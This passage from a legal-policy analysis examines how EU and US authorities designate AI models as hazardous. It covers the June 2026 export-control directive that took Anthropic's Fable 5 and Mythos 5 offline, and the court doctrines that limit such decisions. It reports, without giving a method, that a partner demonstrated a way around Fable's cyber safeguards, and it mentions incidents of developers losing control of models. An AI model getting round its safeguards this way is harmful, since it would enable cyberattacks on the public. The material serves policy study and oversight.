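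The words "or an impact" make this test broader than capability. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for an overall assessment of these criteria. A moderately capable model might therefore qualify partly because it has many users. Osier Research has only a few dozen users, so the case for designating it would depend almost entirely on its capabilities.

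The European Commission says in preliminary guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", which could matter for a developer that adds tools after testing.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the procedure for designating a model. The Commission may also designate a model that the developer should have notified it about but didn't. It must publish a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets. It can update the Annex XIII criteria without a new statute. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Article 52 doesn't specify how sure the Commission must be before it designates a model.

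Designation doesn't take a model off the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the developer takes on extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack.

### What a suspicion is enough for

The scientific panel needs much less evidence to raise an alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

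An alert lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including requesting documents and evaluating the model, but doesn't put the model in the class. A single positive test, like the one in the earlier example of 1,000 models, would justify an alert but would be a weak basis for designation. The EU therefore uses suspicion to get a model examined before anyone decides its developer's obligations, which is roughly how the disability cases suggest a hazard law should use it.

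The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members, currently 31 of 60, to agree to an alert and give facts and reasons for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to launch an investigation, take other measures or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when the panel supplies it.

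The panel may find it hard to get the facts, because its members must be independent of AI developers and outsiders usually know little about an unreleased model. If a third of its members support the request, the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. For Osier Mini, the panel would naturally ask for records of how the company trained the model on Osier Research's answers.

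Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on alerts during the year before its full investigative powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until June 1, 2026, so nobody could have issued an alert in the first ten months of that period.

The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on November 5, mentions a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but it doesn't mention an alert. The Commission hasn't announced a designation either. The largest models are already in the class through their training compute, so the lack of a designation isn't necessarily neglect. Designation matters most for a model like Osier Mini, and the Commission may not yet have found such a model.

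### A threshold that developers may not see

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which calls for the classified benchmark, covers only cyber capabilities. Under section 3 of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read literally, that phrase refers to setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the order doesn't clearly state who decides whether a particular model has crossed that threshold.

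Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, assumes that the NSA decides which models are covered. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he objects that the agency uses a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might never learn that its model is covered.

On paper, designating a model has few consequences. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before those partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although press reports often describe this as a review before public release. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that section 3 doesn't authorize a licensing requirement. Just Security,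 a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without relying on a statute, which the order doesn't do.

Developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, but the agency needs access to a model to assess it. It can test a released model much as a customer would, but it generally needs the developer's help to test an unreleased one. Osier's maker could keep Osier Research out of the benchmark by not taking part. The Congressional Research Service warns of coverage gaps if major developers decline to participate.

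When an official designates a model based on its benchmark score, the test is formally one of present possession, because a benchmark measures what a model can do. But nobody outside the government can check the score or the threshold. The developer has only the official's word that its model is dangerous, so to the developer this looks much like a test of perceived possession.

### What happened after the August deadline

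The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by August 1. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official said this didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and several smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting on August 4 to review the framework.

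Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts US companies' open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on safety grounds. A company can't recall published weights, so a review before release is more valuable for open models than for any others.

The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unclear in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and who may see it.

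There are reasonable arguments for keeping the threshold secret. Developers who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. Foreign intelligence services could learn what American agencies consider dangerous, and perhaps which attacks those agencies think they can stop. These arguments are much weaker for the framework, which the government doesn't treat as classified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling".

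The rule is voluntary for now, so developers can't break it, and complying means being careful. The simplest approach is to ask about every model that might qualify. If officials told Osier's maker that Osier Research was covered and Osier Mini wasn't, the company would know that the threshold lay between them. A large developer with many models could gradually work out roughly where the threshold was, but a company with one model would learn very little.

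Asking whether a model is covered doesn't help before training, when a company decides how much to spend and when it can release the model. A classified threshold therefore does badly on two of the criteria in California's yearly review of SB 53, predictability before training and outside verification. The problem would be much worse if a later law punished developers for releasing covered models without review. Under *McFadden*, the drug case, prosecutors could prove knowledge by showing that the seller knew the features that made a substance illegal, but a developer can't know the features that make its model covered if the government keeps them secret.

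### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Ten days after the order, the administration used a different power, and this time compliance was not voluntary.

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking and had held it back from wide release. On June 9 it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse, while keeping access to the more advanced Mythos 5 tightly limited. Fable 5 roughly corresponded to Osier Public and Mythos 5 to Osier Research. A person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved its deployment, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

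At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company failed to comply. It had roughly 90 minutes to do so, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

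Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The Associated Press called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, ABC News, 2026).

Company staff and officials then met almost every day. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. On June 18, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restrictions.

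The restrictions ended in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed named organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a license, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained blocked. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and by the next day Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

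### The administration's reasons

Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter contained little to support this. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, noted that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave a fuller explanation. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and by this account Anthropic refused. Sacks described the weakness as serious enough to enable a working cyber weapon, and the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Another senior official blamed the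 company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

This argument is serious because Anthropic itself had warned about the underlying ability, so officials didn't need to establish it from scratch. If safeguards are the main thing keeping the public from a dangerous capability, a credible report that they have failed is a good reason to act quickly. The model would have stayed available during a thorough investigation. If the warning did come from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, Amazon had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

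### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

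Anthropic also argued that the government was applying an impossible standard. Before the release, the company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and nobody had found a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had said at launch that somebody probably would find one eventually, so it combined the safeguards with monitoring to detect and stop successful attacks. The company wrote that new releases would essentially halt across the industry if one narrow weakness were enough to recall a model.

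It wanted government officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's comparison with other models is its best argument, since removing Fable would prevent little harm if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But the demonstration showed only the minimum the technique could do. Someone who has found minor flaws with it may find serious ones with more effort, just as a model's first test score can understate its ability. The company's evidence that nobody had found a broader method had a similar weakness, because it too came from failed attempts. The demonstration isn't public, so outsiders can't judge whether Sacks or Anthropic described it more accurately.

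The government's motive was also open to question. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and the administration reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The security concern may still have been real. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), though sharply critical, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its legitimacy would have been easier to judge if the government had published its reasons.

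### Was using the model an export?

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
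- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department inform a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department must see an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up with military intelligence users in certain countries.

Lawyers call the resulting notice an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department sends such letters privately and has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Unlike those letters, which concern physical goods and named customers, this one concerned online access for every foreign national.

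The hardest legal question is whether that access is an export. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the existing controls didn't cover it.

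Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. It could argue that access to a model amounts to access to the technology, because a foreign laboratory could distill the model through its answers, as Osier's maker did with Osier Mini. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program within the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of its source code. The essay concludes that the legal basis is novel and uncertain.

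The worldwide scope was also difficult to justify. The military intelligence rule applies to a short list of countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military services, but finds no precedent for using that concern to restrict everyone.

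Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible. The weights are the clearest example of a controllable technology, though controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The regulations might also cover dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But a blanket ban on access would then make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, so this argument too depends on how well the safeguards work, which is disputed.

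The members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for identifying emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

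### What the officials acted on

No public evidence suggests that either model's abilities changed between June 9 and June 30. Officials had tested Fable 5 before its release, and its underlying capability was undisputed. The officials' confidence in the safeguards changed on June 12.

On June 26, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Four days later, he withdrew the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). He didn't claim that either model had become less capable.

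The legal finding was a prediction that foreign military users might get hold of the models. No public evidence shows that any had obtained them, and a finding of "unacceptable risk" doesn't require that. The directive is therefore an example of a perceived test, but the officials' belief was about who might gain access to a capability, not whether the capability existed.

Doubts about Fable's safeguards don't fully explain why the directive also covered Mythos 5, which few people could use. Mythos 5 was the more capable model, but it became available again before Fable. That order makes sense only if officials considered more than capability. They may have cared mainly about who had access, since they could name every organization using Mythos 5 but had no such control over Fable's users.

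| | EU designation | Executive Order 14409 | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commission | The NSA director, at least on the threshold | The Commerce Secretary |
| On what basis | Equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by published criteria | A classified cyber benchmark | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence |
| What the developer learns | The criteria, and the models on a public list | The assessment, "as appropriate" | The feared risk, without the facts behind it |
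| Effect | Duties to manage risk | Optional government access before release | No foreign access without a license; in practice, a shutdown |
| How it ends | Reassessment, on request after six months | Not specified in the order | Withdrawal by the Secretary |

The directive had by far the harshest effect of the three and came with the least explanation. An emergency may justify acting before giving reasons, but the department had 18 days to provide them afterwards. The department also set no expiry date and published no conditions for lifting the controls, so Anthropic had to negotiate their removal. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed.

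### When a request is enough

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to "a short list of government-approved partners", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had planned a general release but limited it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and it took place the next day. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for future models.

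No official had publicly designated GPT-5.6 or required a license for it. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice. It says this starkly contradicts Order 14409's clause against mandatory licensing. Strictly, the clause limits only section 3 of the order, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls without breaching the order, provided those controls were otherwise lawful.

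Before these events, Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, had described the order as "voluntary in form." After June 12, a company considering a government request knew that a rival's newest models had become unavailable within hours of a letter. If the company agrees to delay a release, officials never have to find that its model is dangerous, so the company has no decision to challenge.

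## Challenging a capability definition in court

A developer can ask a judge to set aside a formal decision it has received or the statute behind such a decision. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether an AI model meets a legal definition of hazardous capability, and there seems to be no lawsuit on record against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Predictions about how judges would treat such a definition therefore have to rely mostly on general law.

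The closest AI rulings concern Anthropic, which the Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) designated a supply chain risk under two separate statutes in March 2026. A federal trial court in California ruled for Anthropic in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in September by two votes to one. Both courts had to decide how far to trust an official who says an AI product endangers national security, and a court reviewing a perceived test would face the same problem. The two courts did not have to decide what Anthropic's model, Claude, can do.

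### Vagueness

Under the Constitution's due process clauses, a law is void if it gives people no fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so vague that officials can enforce it as they please. Courts are strictest with criminal laws and laws that affect speech. They are more forgiving with business regulation, since companies can get legal advice, and with laws that punish only knowing violations.

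A developer's best precedent is probably *Johnson v. United States* (2015). A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". To apply it, judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime, such as attempted burglary, and guess how dangerous it was. They kept disagreeing, and the Supreme Court struck the clause down. Executive Order 14110's phrase "could be easily modified" similarly requires someone to imagine a typical modification and guess how dangerous the result would be. SB 1047's catch-all for other threats "of comparable severity" had some of the same weakness.

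The government can answer from the same opinion, in which the Court did not object to laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to something a person actually did. A judge with one model's test results is much closer to that situation than a judge who has to imagine a typical burglary. SB 53 also gives figures for deaths and damage, and its penalties are civil, so a vagueness challenge to its definition of catastrophic risk would probably fail. A developer would also struggle to argue that it couldn't understand a capability threshold it had written itself, although OpenAI called its own framework ambiguous.

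A law that punished developers for crossing the NSA's classified threshold would be far more open to a court challenge. The government could give fair notice by telling each developer that its model is covered before any duty begins, which is one advantage of designating models by name. But this wouldn't prevent arbitrary enforcement, because without published criteria an official could still single out a company they disliked.

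### Small electric motors and unclear definitions

Even a definition clear enough to be valid will leave some cases open. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) changed who decides those cases, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors.

Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition left unclear whether some motors counted. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, which was enough for the department to win under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference.

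*Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference. A court hearing the motor case today would choose whichever of the two definitions fits the statute better, and the department's expertise would count only as far as it persuaded the judge. The department could still argue that Congress had implicitly left the definition to it, but that argument is less likely to succeed than the one it won with in 2011.

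The same thing could happen to an AI statute. Suppose Congress covered any model that "could reasonably be expected" to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, as the May 2024 text of SB 1047 did. Suppose an agency then announced that in 2028 this meant 6 × 10^24 operations. Before *Loper Bright* in 2024, a developer would have had to show that the agency's reading was unreasonable. Now it could argue that 2 × 10^25 is a better reading, and a judge has no obvious way to get either number from the statute's words. The agency's best reply is that its figure is a factual estimate, since *Loper Bright* largely didn't change how courts defer to agencies on facts.

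Congress can avoid most of this trouble by expressly giving an agency the power to define terms. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites a pesticide law under which a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the EPA "declares to be a pest". The House's AI Incident Reporting Act would similarly let the Commerce Secretary set "capability or other thresholds". The words "or other" could prove valuable because, as *Legal Considerations* warns, an agency with power only to update a compute figure might be unable to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough.

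An agency can also lose by defining a term too broadly, even on a matter of security. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of communications equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. The D.C. Circuit (2024) let the commission keep two Chinese camera makers on the list. But it sent back the commission's definition of "critical infrastructure", which determined where the ban on their cameras applied, because the commission had not justified defining the term so broadly.

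*Loper Bright* matters less for the state laws, because it governs how federal courts read federal statutes.

### How much Congress can delegate

An express grant of power can still be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to give away its power to legislate. In practice, a statute survives if it contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. It has accepted guidance as loose as an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable".

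Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter rule in a 2019 dissent, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would only fill in details. But in 2025 the Court applied the old test again and upheld a telephone subsidy program. Courts have also upheld security laws. In a 2020 case that FindLaw reproduces, the Federal Circuit rejected a nondelegation challenge to a trade law that uses a perceived test with very little detail, namely whether the president determines that imports "threaten to impair the national security".

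A statute that directs an agency to regulate models able to help cause mass casualties should therefore survive a challenge easily. Courts expect more guidance when the delegated power is greater, so a statute would be at more risk if it told the agency to "define frontier models" without giving a purpose or criteria, and then required a license for every such model.

The major questions doctrine affects how courts read a statute, not whether the statute is valid. Under the doctrine, an agency has authority over a matter of great "economic or political significance" only if Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine by name in 2022, against an EPA rule on carbon dioxide from power plants.

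*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical agency that has licensed models by compute for ten years. Then a new kind of AI system appears that needs little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover it. The developers would say that Congress never clearly approved such a large expansion. The agency would say that Congress chose broad words because it couldn't predict the technology, which is roughly what Justice Kagan argued in her dissent in the power plant case. The agency's position would be much stronger if the statute had mentioned capability from the start.

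Applications of old statutes to AI are the most vulnerable to challenge under the major questions doctrine. For example, the June 2026 directive against Anthropic applied a 2018 export law to online access. The government could reply that courts have seldom applied the doctrine to national security. That reply became weaker in February 2026, when the Supreme Court held that an emergency powers law didn't authorize tariffs. However, only three justices relied on the doctrine, and the others in the majority relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

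### Findings based on disputed tests

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs most federal agencies, lets a court set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge checks whether the agency considered what Congress wanted it to consider, dealt with the important aspects of the problem and gave an explanation that fits the evidence, but doesn't rerun the tests. A court can therefore set aside a correct decision because the agency reasoned badly. It can also uphold a decision that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong.

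Suppose an official designates Osier Mini because one laboratory got it to break into a practice network, although the company's own testers had failed. The official would probably win in court by explaining that one success proves more than several failures, but would probably lose if the laboratory had given the model a stolen password and the decision never mentioned it. Courts give agencies the most leeway on predictions at the edge of scientific knowledge, which would often include forecasts about AI capabilities.

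The California case shows that an official can lose even with that leeway. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's whole case. The main risk the memorandum described was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't do this, because it has no access to a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests and approves every replacement.

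The government then changed its argument and said that Anthropic might poison a future version, but conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also publicly ordered the designation one business day before an official wrote the memorandum. The day after the designation became final, the same official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

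A developer could use much of this to challenge a finding about a model. If the record supported Anthropic's comparison of Fable with other public models, an official who restricted only Fable would need to explain why. The government usually replies that an agency may deal with a problem one step at a time. That answer is fair only if the official plans to examine the other models.

Decisions under a present test are the easiest to challenge on this ground, because the official has to justify a conclusion about what the model can do. Decisions under a perceived test are easier to defend. If the official only has to show that a capability can't be ruled out, conflicting results practically prove the government's case. A legislature that lowers the standard of proof therefore also makes the decision harder to overturn, even if it doesn't intend to.

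### Evidence the developer can't see

Hesai is a Chinese company that makes laser sensors for self-driving cars. The Defense Department put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies" in January 2024, then removed it and relisted it that October, without showing it the evidence first. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit held that this violated due process.

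Under the ruling, the government must show a company the unclassified material it intends to rely on, and let the company respond, before it makes such a designation final. The right applies when a designation both damages a company's reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. The government may protect classified information, but it needs a more specific reason than national security to postpone the whole process. The department suggested that a warned company might move assets to hide its foreign ties. The court replied that Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was a target. Hesai also didn't have to show that its response would have changed the result.

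The ruling has limits. Four days earlier, the same court had rejected a due process claim by the drone maker DJI over the same list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). DJI had argued only that the label broadly shut it out of its trade, which is harder to prove than losing a specific right.

Lin applied *Hesai* to Anthropic nine days after that decision came out. She noted that advance notice would have been useful because Anthropic could easily have corrected the department's misunderstanding of how Claude works.

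The NSA's assessments under Order 14409 probably don't trigger these rights. Participation is voluntary, so the label takes nothing away from the developer. The June directive more likely does, because it stopped Anthropic from serving foreign users without a license. The government's best argument would be urgency, since a working method for bypassing Fable's safeguards could spread within hours. Urgency might excuse a delay in hearing from the company, but probably not one of 18 days.

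The hardest case would be a binding designation based entirely on a classified benchmark. Under *Hesai*, a company gets only the unclassified material, which might be a letter stating that the model had exceeded a threshold. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group, the D.C. Circuit noted that it had never decided whether a designation may depend critically on classified evidence that the target hasn't seen. An agency could lower the risk by writing an unclassified summary, or by letting employees with security clearances see the results. Unlike most targets of secret evidence, a developer can run its own tests on the model, but it can't prove that the model is below a threshold it doesn't know.

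### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops someone from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justification. A licensing system for speech also needs clear limits on officials' discretion, short deadlines and quick access to a court.

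A developer challenging a license requirement for releasing a model on free speech grounds would first have to show that the release is speech. The closest precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who in the 1990s needed an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. A Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, because they gave officials boundless discretion and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Developers can still use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

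The government would argue that requiring a license for model weights is like requiring one for a machine, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas but nobody reads billions of weights. The developer would answer that people use models mainly to get information, which the First Amendment gives them a right to receive.

Whether a rule restricts speech or conduct may depend on the capability. A rule against advice on making a virus looks like a restriction on the content of speech, because the danger comes from what the words say, while a rule against an agent that breaks into a power company looks more like ordinary regulation of conduct. A court can allow a restriction even on pure speech if the danger is great enough. In 1979 a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others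 published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

A rule would be most exposed to this challenge if it required a license to publish weights whenever an official suspected a hazardous capability, and set no deadline for the official's decision. SB 53 is much safer because it doesn't require anyone to get permission to release a model. But it does require developers to publish material about risk, and the First Amendment also limits what the government can force people to say. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online companies write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful content. SB 53 should be easier to defend because it requires a company to describe the dangers of its own product, not to give an opinion on other people's speech.

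A suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may give an early indication of how courts will treat such a challenge. It contests a different California law, which requires developers to disclose what is in their training data. The trial court refused to block the law. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, the state has asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm that decision, arguing that the law serves "an important governmental interest".

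### Deference on national security

The D.C. Circuit reviewed Anthropic's other designation, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's holding that the department "had ample support for its conclusion". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority said courts owe the department "more deference" on national security assessments. CCIA, a technology industry group, had supported Anthropic in the case.

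The definitions, as well as deference, help explain why the two courts disagreed. The statute in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin held that even with "maximum deference", nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic would do anything covert. The 2018 act has a similar list but ends it with "otherwise manipulate". The D.C. Circuit majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, which requires no bad motive. Anthropic had refused to let the department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On the majority's reading, a supplier that can enforce such limits may be a supply chain risk whatever its reasons for imposing them.

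Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor that openly enforces its contract is certain to be manipulating the product. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different meaning.

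This kind of deference protects a perceived test the most. Evidence can contradict a finding that a model *has* a capability, but a finding that it *may* cause harm is a prediction, which is very hard to disprove. If judges also defer to the official's prediction, the developer has little left to argue. A consumer protection agency that acted on the same evidence would get less deference, and a court could more easily find its suspicion unreasonable.

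At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier could be enough to justify the label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Taken literally, that reasoning would let almost any frontier model meet a test based on perceived capability, since all of them are unpredictable. Lin, by contrast, did not accept in her ruling that a worry that applies to many suppliers was a reason to punish only one.

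In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The case was still pending in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to take it because the court has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

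### What courts can't review

Congress can also limit review directly. The 2018 supply chain act requires an agency to notify the company before acting, except in cases of "urgent national security interest" (U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*). The company can then challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit. The Export Control Reform Act, passed the same year, protects the government much more by exempting export control decisions from most of the APA, including the sections that allow courts to set aside arbitrary decisions.

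Anthropic therefore couldn't have won an ordinary APA case by showing that the June directive was poorly reasoned. It could still have brought constitutional claims, because courts don't assume that Congress meant to shut those out. It could also have argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, since giving someone online access to a model arguably isn't an export. But a company making this argument outside the APA has to show that the agency plainly went beyond its authority. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate late throw in football. *Loper Bright* doesn't directly help, because that decision rests on the APA.

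The department also withdrew the controls before any court ruled. Normally that makes a lawsuit moot, meaning there is nothing left to decide. *Hesai* partly helps developers here, because the court let that case continue when the government hadn't shown that the old designation no longer had any effect or that the same conduct wouldn't recur. Lutnick had reserved the right to change the license requirements, which would help Anthropic argue that its dispute wasn't moot.

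### Challenging an EU designation

If the European Commission designates a developer's model, the developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It normally has about two months to file. The court can annul the decision if the Commission lacked the power to make it, broke an essential procedural rule, misread the law or misused its powers. On complex technical questions, the judges mostly look for a manifest error, but they also check that the facts are accurate, that the Commission gave reasons and that it heard the company first. The designation stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

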